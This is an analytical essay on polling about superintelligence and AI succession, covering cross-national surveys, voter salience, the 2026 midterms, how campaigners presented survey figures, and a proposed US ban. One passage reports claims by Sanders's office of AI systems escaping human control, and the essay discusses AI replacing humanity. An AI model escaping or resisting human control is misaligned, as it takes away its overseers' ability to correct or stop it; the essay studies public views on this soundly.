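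An older Ipsos survey asked people in 34 countries whether a rogue AI program could cause problems around the world that year, and 27% thought so. The World Economic Forum (2023) reports that concern was significantly higher in India, Indonesia and China. These were only forecasts for a single year, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that Asian publics see no danger in AI escaping human control.

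The surveys by Coleman and colleagues on whether human extinction would be bad also found little difference between Chinese and American respondents, but the Chinese sample was so small that the surveys could have missed a real difference of ten points.

Differences in trust in government also make countries harder to compare. If people in Southeast Asia trust their governments to regulate AI, they may welcome powerful systems because they expect officials to stay in charge of them, which is almost the opposite of accepting AI in the officials' place. In Britain, *UK Compass* found that 80% of adults distrusted the government's ability to control AI. A Briton might therefore support a ban that a Singaporean would oppose, because they disagree about whether regulation will work, even if AI succession would horrify them equally.

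The claim about Asian publics is therefore unproven, and the evidence on safety leans against it. Newer surveys may help test it. Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Indonesia, Japan and Vietnam, for a study reported by GZERO Media (2026). Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. But some may have ranked it highly because they worry about jobs, and an average across 15 countries is weak evidence about any one of them.

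No known survey has asked representative samples in both Asia and the West whether they would accept AI succession. Researchers could ask this using the model question proposed earlier, which avoids the word "superintelligence". The samples would need to include rural and offline respondents, which would probably require in-person interviews in some countries.

Pollsters comparing countries should ask about milder cases as well as the permanent transfer of power to AI. One such case is an AI system that runs a city's traffic and that people can switch off. If respondents in one country rated every case as more acceptable, including ones that hardly anyone objects to, researchers would suspect that people in the two countries use the scale differently. If the countries differed only on the permanent transfer of power, that would be much better evidence of a real disagreement about humanity's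 place.

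## How much voters care about the question

Most Americans tell pollsters they want restrictions on advanced AI. Whether the issue would change anyone's vote depends largely on its salience, meaning how important it is to a voter compared with other issues.

Suppose 70,000 of a district's 100,000 voters want to prohibit superintelligence and 10,000 oppose a prohibition. If 1% of the supporters would abandon a representative who opposed it, she would lose 700 votes by doing so. Suppose also that the opponents care more, perhaps because many of them work in the industry, and 10% of them would abandon her for supporting it. She would then lose 1,000 votes by supporting the prohibition, so she would lose fewer by siding with the minority.

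Low salience also makes it easier for Congress not to pass a law on AI, since its leaders can spend the session on prices or a war without annoying many voters. Voters who have barely thought about an issue may also change their minds once they hear the other side's advertisements.

### Expecting extinction without making AI a priority

The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction and 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

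By subtraction, only about 2% of voters both thought human extinction from AI likely and ranked AI in their top two issues. Voters who thought extinction likely were hardly more inclined than other voters to rank AI that highly (about 7% compared with about 5%). About two-thirds of the voters who prioritised AI did not call extinction likely, and many of them were probably thinking of jobs or children.

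The words "don't care" in the title overstate the result, because someone who ranked AI third, behind rent and healthcare, counts the same in this poll as someone who never thinks about it. Still, it is surprising that so few people who expect extinction put AI among their top two issues.

One explanation is that the answers are shallow. People may call extinction "likely" without believing it the way they believe their rent will go up. Coleman and colleagues found that people gave extinction low probabilities, which supports this explanation. But some people may sincerely expect extinction in the distant future, which would give them little reason to vote on it this year.

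Another possible explanation is that people feel powerless. A voter who takes the danger seriously may not know of any candidate who could reduce it. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports that 57% of Americans think the world is moving too fast for them to keep up, and 79% worry that the government has no plan for AI displacing entire industries. These results fit the explanation but don't test it, because neither is about extinction. But voters give high priority to other problems they can do little about personally, such as wars.

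Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks the danger will stay theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives. The poll offers some support for this. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. Jain compares this to abortion before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade in 2022. He argues that polls had shown that ending Roe was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans.

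Concern can also fade after a crisis. In June 2022, after a gunman attacked a school in Uvalde, Texas, 55% of registered voters told Gallup that gun policy was extremely important to their vote. By October, 38% did, according to The Hill's *Economy, abortion, crime top voters' concerns before midterms*. The figure for abortion fell by only one point over the same period, to 42%, perhaps because the Supreme Court's abortion decision continued to affect people while the shooting left the news. If so, an AI accident with no lasting effects might raise concern for a few months, whereas permanent job losses might raise it for years.

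Pollsters could test these explanations by asking people who expect extinction when they think it will happen, whether any politician could prevent it, and why they rank other issues higher.

### Polls after the summer of 2026

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) attributes growing public concern partly to a series of AI-enabled hacks in 2026. If such incidents were enough to make AI a leading election issue, polls taken that autumn should show it.

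Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (October 2026) found that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote. AI ranked eleventh out of 16 issues, one point below gun policy and three points above the environment and climate. Among Democratic voters, 54% called AI very important, compared with 34% of Republican voters.

In a poll published shortly before the election, AP-NORC asked registered voters what Congress should prioritise. National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* reports the results. The table compares the three polls.

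| Poll | What respondents said about AI | Share | Leading issue in the same poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | One of my top two issues | 6% | — |
| Pew Research Center, October 2026 | Very important to my vote | 44% | The economy, 84% |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | New laws regulating AI should be a high priority for Congress | about 40% | Lowering living costs, about 80% |

The difference between The Argument's 6% and Pew's 44% doesn't show that the issue became more important to voters over the summer. Pew let respondents call all 16 issues very important, while The Argument let them name only two, so Pew's figure would have been higher even if nobody had changed their mind.

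AP-NORC's results show more clearly that people can support something without considering it a priority. The share of voters who wanted new AI laws to be a high priority was about half the share of adults who had stressed human control of AI in AP-NORC's September poll. Some people may want control without new laws, but many probably want both and care more about the cost of living.

Gizmodo reports that in early 2026, Blue Rose Research found that AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues but had gained more importance over the previous year than any other. This is the best sign that voters are coming to care more about AI. But an issue that starts near the bottom has more room to rise, so the gain doesn't mean AI will reach the top.

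### An experiment with candidates

Asking people how important an issue is doesn't show what they would do about it. The Institute for Family Studies, a research organisation that has warned against stopping states from regulating AI, tried to find out by describing candidates to voters. It surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, including a national sample and larger local samples in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Michigan, Tennessee and Utah. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports the results.

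Each respondent considered a candidate for their district in the 2026 election. The researchers randomly assigned the candidate a party (Democrat or Republican) and one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harms to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power generation for AI data centres. Respondents then said whether the position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

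Each respondent saw only one of six combinations. The researchers scored each combination by subtracting the percentage of people who said "less likely" from the percentage who said "more likely". Random assignment made the groups alike on average, so differences between their scores should come mainly from the candidate's party and position.

Supporting liability for harms to children helped candidates of both parties, especially with their own party's voters. Supporting limits on state regulation hurt Republican candidates, including among Republican-leaning voters, in the 17 states where Donald Trump did best in 2024, but not in other states. Democrats disliked faster power permits, while Republicans had mixed views.

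Toscano and Stone found that Republican-leaning voters in the most Democratic states favoured Republican candidates who would limit state regulation of AI. Such a candidate might benefit in a primary there, even if the position didn't help in the general election. Their conclusion that no pro-AI position is a winner for politicians is therefore too strong for their own results.

The experiment is also weak evidence of how many votes would change. A loyal Republican who becomes "more likely" to vote for a Republican was probably going to do so anyway. Respondents learned about only one position, whereas real voters also think about prices, abortion and the president. Toscano and Stone themselves advise taking what people say about changing their vote "with a grain of salt". A more realistic test would show respondents two candidates who differ on several issues and ask them to choose one.

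None of the positions concerned superintelligence. Someone who would punish a candidate for protecting a company whose chatbot harmed a child might not punish the same candidate for opposing a ban on superintelligence. The harm to the child is easier to picture, and it is clearer who should be held liable. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with positions on a permanent ban, a conditional prohibition and mandatory safety standards.

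### What voters said they would do

Bryson Gillette's September 2026 survey appeared in the press days before the midterm elections, under a headline that superintelligent AI could affect how Americans vote. Mousicos argues that fear of AI could affect the election because most voters opposed companies building superintelligence and most expected humans to have little or no control over it. But neither result measures whether these opinions affect votes, since voters could hold both and still choose a candidate because of petrol prices.

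Data for Progress and Guardrails Action, which campaigns for AI regulation, polled more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who received money from super PACs (political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums) backed by AI companies or their executives, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026). About three in five Republicans said the same.

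Voters would often find it difficult to reject candidates funded by AI money. They would have to know who funded a candidate, and a Republican would have to dislike the money more than the prospect of a Democrat winning. AI money also funded both sides of the debate over regulation, so rejecting candidates who took it wouldn't necessarily mean voting for stricter rules.

### The November 2026 midterms

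Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, and many of their candidates had campaigned against data centres or the AI industry. Townhall's *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning* (2026) reports what nearly 80,000 voters said in exit polls had influenced them.

| Issue | Crucial or major factor in the vote |
|---|---|
| Government corruption | 90% |
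| Cost of living | 89% |
| Iran war | 74% |
| Immigration enforcement | 73% |
| AI and data centres | 56% |

*Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 23% of voters in NBC's exit poll called the issue crucial and 33% called it a major factor. It describes the issue simply as data centres, but the poll combined AI and data centres in one item. The 56% total is therefore weak evidence that AI mattered to most voters, since someone worried only about electricity bills would have said yes. Respondents could also call every issue a major factor, and AI came last of the five. When CBS asked voters to choose the single most important issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second (CBS News, 2026).

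Local referendums are better evidence of what people will do, because residents voted directly on data centres without having to choose a party. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that voters approved 40 of 41 measures restricting data centres, though that count includes a Kansas measure against a type of battery storage. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) counts nearly 40 measures in ten states and reports that 77% of voters rejected data-centre development.

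These votes show that people will act against AI infrastructure near their homes, but their reasons often had little to do with what AI might become. Survey researchers writing in The Conversation asked 1,000 adults in August to explain their views on data centres, and 28% mentioned the environment, while 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry. Residents are also more likely to organise a referendum where somebody wants to build, so the towns that voted were not a random sample of the country.

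It is harder to show that AI changed how people voted for Congress. In the August survey, 48% of people who opposed local data centres planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25% for a Republican. Opposition was still associated with support for Democrats after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But the survey measured how people planned to vote, not whether they had changed their vote. Some voters may also have turned against data centres because Trump promoted them.

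CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) offers direct evidence that many opponents of data centres did not switch parties. Most Republicans in its exit poll opposed a new data centre in their area, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Any who did switch had other reasons to do so. CBS News (2026) calls the election a referendum on Trump, and about four in ten voters in the AP Voter Poll said they had voted to express opposition to him, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

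Individual races are also inconclusive. Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who both wrote state AI laws, won seats in the House. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary in June even though Public First, a pro-regulation funding group (not the polling firm of the same name), spent $15 million supporting him. Leading the Future, which favours light regulation, spent $8 million opposing him.

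Of the 17 congressional candidates Public First backed, 10 won, compared with 41 of the 48 backed by Leading the Future. NDTV Profit notes that many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats and had little record on AI, so its higher success rate doesn't mean voters preferred light regulation. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) adds that both groups largely stopped supporting candidates directly in most general elections.

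To measure whether voters switched candidates, researchers would need to interview the same people before and after an election and compare their votes with their earlier plans. They could then check whether people worried about AI switched more often in races where the candidates disagreed about it than in races where they agreed. No known study of the midterms has done this for superintelligence.

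Politicians may respond to public concern even if it changes few votes. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had wanted his state to be the centre of AI development, but he announced a halt to new data-centre permits before losing to a Democrat who campaigned on the issue. In Florida, Byron Donalds publicly backed state AI regulation after Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for him, and he was elected governor. Both men may have had other reasons, but a candidate who fears losing even a few thousand votes can change position before anyone knows whether those voters would have switched.

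## How campaigners and their opponents use the figures

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a conditional prohibition, and promoted Bryson Gillette's survey alongside it. Most people who heard about the survey probably saw only two or three of its percentages in a press release or news story.

### The 95% who "don't want a race"

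*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Max Tegmark as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This is the press release from the launch, although FLI's website dates it to March 2026.

None of the reported answers mentioned a race. The Future of Life Institute reports that 5% of adults wanted the technology developed "as quickly as possible", and Tegmark evidently subtracted them from the total and counted everyone else as not wanting a race. The table applies the same subtraction to the other answers about superhuman AI. The 11% comes from subtracting the 5% from the share that Bryson Gillette calls "bought in".

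| View of superhuman AI | Chose it | Did not choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% | 70% |
| Develop it only once it is shown to be safe and controllable | 34% | 66% |
| "Ambiguous" | 16% | — |
| Develop it through normal business processes | about 11% | about 89% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% | 95% |
| Remainder | about 4% | — |

Someone who says "I don't want a race" normally means they would rather there wasn't one. The 16% whom Bryson Gillette classed as ambiguous had not said that, and the 11% may even have been content with a race, since competing to finish first is a normal business process. Tegmark could reply that anyone who wanted a race would have chosen the fastest option, but people can accept a race without asking for one.

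An opponent could use the same subtraction to claim that 70% of Americans don't want a permanent ban on superintelligence. This would be just as misleading, because many of the 70% wanted proof of safety first and might accept a ban if there were no other option.

The word "race" is also a problem, because politicians often use it for competition between countries. In the same survey, 59% called competing with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI. At least 54% of adults must therefore belong to Tegmark's 95% and also consider that competition a good reason to develop it.

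Tegmark had a strong result even without the 95%, since four times as many people objected to developing superhuman AI under current conditions as were content with it (64% to 16%). But in the Fortune article *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, Nolan (2025) repeated the 95% without explaining where it came from. Nolan also repeated FLI's claim that only 5% support the status quo of unregulated development. If the status quo means companies building AI through normal business processes, up to 16% support it.

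### How the 64% lost the word "never"

The 64% figure for opposition to superhuman AI combines people who said "never" with people who wanted proof of safety first. The table shows how the figure was presented, from the survey to the news.

| Where the figure appeared | What the 64% were said to want |
|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette's results | No development ever, or only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe |
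| FLI's results page, 19 October 2025 | No development until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever |
| FLI's press release, 22 October 2025 | No development until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable |
| Fortune, 22 October 2025 | No development until it is provably safe and controllable |

FLI left "never" out of the press release. The release is not exactly false, because the 30% who chose "never" also oppose development before scientists agree. But "until" implies that all 64% would accept superintelligence afterwards, and only 34% gave an answer like that.

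This change makes the public sound more moderate than it was, though a campaign group might be expected to exaggerate opposition. It also makes the public seem to support the statement FLI was launching, which would allow superintelligence once scientists were satisfied and the public agreed.

FLI also added "scientific agreement", which was not part of the answer people chose. Some of the 34% might have accepted confirmation from a government regulator. On a separate question about who should determine how advanced AI develops, about half of respondents favoured scientific organisations, meaning many wanted someone else to decide.

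Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported both parts of the 64% figure and put the 30% figure directly under its headline. Transformer disclosed that FLI, the sponsor, donates to its publisher, but this didn't prevent the more accurate report.

The strongest claim in the press release came from Anthony Aguirre, who runs FLI. He said companies were racing towards smarter-than-human AI "designed to replace people", and complained that none of them had asked humanity whether this was acceptable. "We did," he said, "and they think it's unacceptable." FLI had surveyed 2,000 adults in one country, and its questions about superhuman AI did not describe the technology as designed to replace anyone.

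### Public support as a condition for lifting a ban

The Statement on Superintelligence would keep the prohibition in place until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and there was "strong public buy-in". The second condition could give polls a formal role in policy, since a survey is the obvious way to measure public support. The statement doesn't specify a method, a level of support or a country, so a parliamentary vote or a referendum could also be used.

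Bryson Gillette's results give a rough estimate of how support could change if scientists reached a consensus. If everyone acted on the answer they gave in 2025, the 34% who wanted proof would join the 16% who were already content, bringing support to 50%. Adding everyone whose answer was ambiguous or unclassified would bring it to 70%. The Future of Life Institute called 80% support for Statement A in its February 2026 poll "a clear public mandate". If strong buy-in requires that much support, superintelligence would stay illegal unless some of the 30% who said "never" changed their minds.

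The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. That describes the first condition well but leaves out the second, which would let people who object to AI succession stop it even if they accept the scientists' judgment.

If polls could lift a ban, companies would have a reason to spend heavily on changing public opinion, and campaigners to spend against them. FLI already advertises, and its Protect What's Human campaign will spend up to $8 million, beginning in five states, according to *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). Advertising is a legitimate way to persuade people, but both sides would also want to choose the poll question. A legislature could prevent this by deciding years in advance on the wording, the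 sample and the required majority.

Voters seem to like having a say over AI but not to care much about it. In FLI's February 2026 poll, 66% agreed that decisions about AI's role in society should require democratic support, and 10% disagreed. FLI also showed voters pairs of principles and asked which they supported more. The 33 scores average 50%, which is consistent with each score being the share of pairings that a principle won.

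| Principle | Score | Rank out of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity must remain in control of AI | 70% | 1 |
| Companies must not exploit children through AI | 69% | 2 |
| No superintelligence without scientific consensus and strong public support | 43% | joint 25 |
| AI must not irreversibly reduce humanity's agency over its future | 40% | joint 28 |
| Decisions about AI's role in society require democratic support | 30% | 33 |

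Voters may have accepted a low-scoring principle but cared more about protecting children. Still, the condition that would give the public a say over superintelligence depends on a principle that came last. The principle closest to ruling out AI succession also scored low, even though human control came first. Voters may have found a loss of agency in the distant future harder to picture than an AI they couldn't switch off.

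### The "race to replace"

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) commissioned this poll to test the principles of the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which a coalition of conservative, progressive, religious and labour groups announced on 4 March 2026. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (FLI, 2026) says humanity faces a "race to replace" in which AI takes over from people as creators, carers and companions, and then in most jobs and decision-making roles. It adds that an "influential fringe even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself".

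The declaration therefore describes two kinds of replacement, one in people's lives and one of humanity itself, and only the second is AI succession. FLI's report on the poll, published on the declaration's website, says that voters reject the "race to replace" but doesn't specify which kind. There is some evidence that they reject replacement in people's lives, since 73% chose a statement that AI should not replace relationships with family, friends and community. The only evidence about the replacement of humanity is the phrase "serve people, not replace them", in a statement that also covered privacy and corporate liability. Because 80% chose that statement, someone who has just read about the fringe could easily think that 80% had rejected AI succession.

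"Altering or replacing" also combines people who want to alter humanity with people who want to replace it, though the two groups disagree. One of the two links at the end of the declaration is to "The Merge", a blog post by Sam Altman of OpenAI about people merging with machines. Transhumanists who want to merge with machines may oppose human extinction as strongly as the declaration's signatories do.

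Some supporters think the danger extends well beyond a fringe. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, who co-wrote the experiment on candidates' AI positions, said in the launch announcement that Silicon Valley and the federal government were engaged in a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person". FLI's poll did not measure how many people share his suspicion, and a poll can't establish what companies or officials intend.

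The announcement also mixed two measures of popularity. It said that 83% agreed with "the most popular principle", that humanity must remain in control of AI. This principle came first in the paired comparison, but 85% agreed with another one, that humans should be able to understand and override AI systems. The difference is trivial. More importantly, the announcement didn't mention that the prohibition on superintelligence finished in the bottom third of the paired comparison.

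### The bill to ban superintelligence

BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders, in calling for AI regulation, cited Semafor and Gallup surveys in which 70% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast and 97% said AI safety should be regulated. He told Congress to listen to the American people and not just the billionaires promoting AI. But the surveys' 97% figure doesn't establish which rules people want. That 97% must include many who would be satisfied with safety tests, and some AI executives want federal rules too.

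Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 without citing a poll, and the announcement that accompanied the bill's text on 23 September did not cite one either. In the first announcement, Sanders's office instead described recent incidents in which AI systems had escaped human control, and quoted promises by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to stop development if it became unsafe. Sanders did say in that announcement that the American people and people throughout the world must determine humanity's future.

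A poll arrived between the two announcements. Data for Progress published its result, 68% support among likely voters, on 9 September, and Common Dreams described it as more than two-thirds of voters agreeing with the proposal. Those voters could not have known what the text would say. The description they heard apparently covered the pause and the permanent ban, but several parts of the bill might have changed their answers:

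- People who violated the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be forced to dissolve.
- A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would monitor advanced systems and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.
- The government would use export controls to help prevent other countries from building it.

The penalties might not have reduced support. In FLI's February poll, 77% agreed with criminal penalties for executives responsible for AI that exploits children or causes catastrophic harm. But the bill would punish people for building a system before it had harmed anyone.

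The definition of superintelligence could matter more. Common Dreams' report on the poll described superintelligence as programs that can surpass human cognition and resist being shut down. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes the bill's definition, released two weeks later, which covers AI that exceeds human performance across most domains or can destroy or disempower humanity. Because meeting either condition is enough, the bill would also ban a superhuman system that always obeyed its operators.

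An earlier summary, quoted in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), was broader still, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a wide range of tasks. That could include what Bryson Gillette called expert-level AI. Only 17% of adults in FLI's 2025 survey said that nobody should ever develop expert-level AI.

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. Democrats who might run for president in 2028 were more cautious. In Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), the progressive pollster Adam Carlson called it "a big strategic error" for the party not to lead on the issue, and warned that Vice President JD Vance could do so first by supporting a moratorium on data centres. Carlson's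 advice is about winning elections, so it depends on how much voters care about the issue as well as which policies they support.

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Its sponsors wanted Democrats to make it a priority if the party won the midterms. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and President Trump could veto it. He told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", though he seems to have meant AI in general, since he had just ordered his administration to call AI "super intelligence". Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers, which is much harder to get than two-thirds support in a poll.

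A poll on state AI laws matched its sponsor's political demand more closely. In November 2025 the campaign group Demand Progress wanted Democratic leaders in Congress to oppose a bill that would stop states from regulating AI. Its poll of 2,257 likely voters asked about this directly, and 70% of Democrats wanted their leaders to oppose the bill, while 15% wanted them to support it. Demand Progress still had an interest in the result, but nobody had to infer what voters wanted their leaders to do from a question about something else.

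### What opponents answer

Officials in the Trump administration have mostly disputed the danger and defended economic growth, without questioning the polls. Transformer reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, dismissed existential risk from AI shortly before FLI launched its statement, and that David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering". If they are right, the public's fears are mistaken even if most people share them.

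Competition with China is a different objection because it can be valid even if superintelligence is dangerous. If the United States stopped developing it and China continued, Americans would face the same technology without controlling it. The bill's sponsors propose international agreements and export controls in response, but nobody knows whether these would work. The Data for Progress question, as Common Dreams describes it, doesn't mention China, so the 68% figure doesn't measure how many voters would support a ban that other countries ignored.

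Other critics see warnings of catastrophe as advertising. According to Axios, they argue that such warnings make AI companies look more powerful than they are, and that society should focus on how the technology affects people now. If they are right, poll respondents who read that superhuman AI could be near are reacting to the industry's own marketing. A supporter of a ban could reply that banning something impossible would do little harm. That reply works for a ban on superintelligence alone, but not for a pause on advanced AI, which would stop systems that companies can already build.

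Critics of polling by campaign groups can point to the AI Policy Institute's own statement that it exists to "both gauge and shape public opinion" on AI and to pressure lawmakers to act. An organisation that wants to shape opinion as well as measure it has a reason to ask questions that produce large majorities, and to publish the largest ones. Such polls may also influence later ones, if people hear that most voters hold a view and decide that it is sensible to agree.

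In their defense, the campaigners publish enough of their results for critics to find the weaknesses, including the ones described above, and FLI has invited independent researchers to repeat its work. They can also point to AP-NORC's similar result on human control, although there is less independent evidence on superintelligence.

Opponents can also cite older results. AI Impacts lists a US survey in which 31% supported and 27% opposed developing high-level machine intelligence, defined as machines that perform almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it is poor evidence of current opinion, but it suggests that many Americans had no settled view of human-level AI before companies and campaigners began telling them about it.

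### From public opinion to a prohibition

Campaigners rarely set out their argument in full, but Aguirre and Sanders seem to have something like this in mind:

1. Most people reject AI succession.
2. Building superintelligence would expose everyone to a serious risk of it.
3. Nobody may expose people to such a risk without their consent.
4. Governments should therefore prohibit superintelligence until the public consents.

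No poll has established the first premise, but the argument doesn't need it. If consent is required, the argument needs to show only that people haven't given it, and the evidence for that is much better. Only 16% of adults were content for companies to develop superhuman AI under current conditions. Undecided people aren't opponents, but they haven't agreed either, so Tegmark could say that 84% of Americans have not agreed to superintelligence. That would be more accurate than his 95% and more useful to the argument.

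The second premise is about what superintelligence would do, so polls can't establish it. Many successionists would accept it, since they expect AI to replace humanity. People who think superintelligence is impossible, or that engineers will be able to control it, would reject the premise.

The third premise is the hardest to defend as it stands. If everyone had to consent, a single objector could block superintelligence forever. A ban would also fail to meet that requirement, because people who hope AI will cure their illness never agreed to give up that chance. Inventors also didn't ask permission before changing everyone's lives with the printing press and the internet.

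Campaigners could answer that succession differs from those inventions because nobody could opt out of it or reverse it. Someone who dislikes social media can stay off it, and a government that regrets allowing it can regulate it later. This is a good reason to require a collective decision before anyone takes the risk. Legislators can use polls to learn what the public thinks, but a poll result doesn't amount to public consent. A collective decision normally comes from an elected legislature or a referendum, where people debate the question and have to live with the result.

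Which public decides also matters. Americans are about 4% of the world's population. Refusing to allow superintelligence in the United States would be a decision about American law, but allowing it would expose everyone else to the risks. On the campaigners' own reasoning, American opinion could justify an American ban but could not provide the public support needed to lift a worldwide one.

### Whether uninformed opinions count

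Rethink Priorities has warned about "pseudo-opinions" in polling on superintelligence, which few people have thought about for long. If the public is too poorly informed for its answers to count, medical ethics suggests that the argument for waiting becomes stronger, because the public hasn't validly consented. A doctor may not operate on a patient who agreed without understanding the operation, but must usually respect a competent patient's refusal even if the patient knows little about surgery.

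The comparison is imperfect because a patient refuses only for themselves, while a voter who supports a ban also refuses for neighbours who may want the technology, which requires better reasons. Campaigners also rely on today's uninformed majority against superintelligence. If opinion changed and they dismissed a majority in favour as uninformed, they would have to argue that the difference between consent and refusal justifies treating the two majorities differently.

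Most respondents can contribute little to the technical question of whether engineers can control an AI system. But how much risk to accept for a cure, or whether one minds humanity coming to an end, depends on what people value, and experts have no special authority over that. A poll is therefore more useful for finding out what risks people will accept than for estimating how large those risks are.

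### Whether a majority can show that succession would be bad

Public opposition could bear on the value of succession, as well as on who may decide, because people's wishes may be part of what makes an outcome good or bad. If most people want humanity to continue, succession would frustrate a wish that many of them hold deeply. A successionist could accept this and reply that trillions of happy successors would outweigh it. Opponents might answer that beings who will exist only if we create them have no claim to be created, but surveys cannot settle this ethical dispute.

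The second is that a majority's judgment may be evidence. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, showed that if voters judge independently and each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large group is very likely to be right. With 1,001 voters, the majority is right about 90% of the time if each voter has a 52% chance of being right, but only about 10% of the time if each has a 48% chance.

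Poll respondents probably don't meet these conditions. They have seen many of the same films and news stories, so their mistakes are not independent. Successionists also argue that humans are biased in favour of their own species, which would put each person's chance of being right below one half. Opponents think this loyalty is reasonable, or even a moral insight. Neither side can use the theorem to show that it is right, because they would first have to agree on how reliable human judgment is.

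The case for letting the public decide doesn't depend on the public being right. People accept election results they consider mistaken because the alternative is that whoever feels most certain gets their way. A successionist who accepts this can publish books, hold symposiums and try to persuade the majority, but must not build a successor while the majority refuses. A successionist who says the stakes are too high for democracy gives everyone else the same excuse, including an opponent of AI who is convinced that sabotaging a data centre would save humanity.

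Campaigners also need an argument for moving from public refusal of superintelligence to a ban on it. If the public is entitled to decide whether anyone builds superintelligence, it is presumably entitled to decide how to prevent or control it. Voters in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll preferred mandatory safety standards to a temporary ban, though that ban was broader than one on superintelligence. If voters also preferred standards to a ban on superintelligence alone, a campaigner who relies on public opinion would have to accept standards or justify the ban by arguing that standards would fail.
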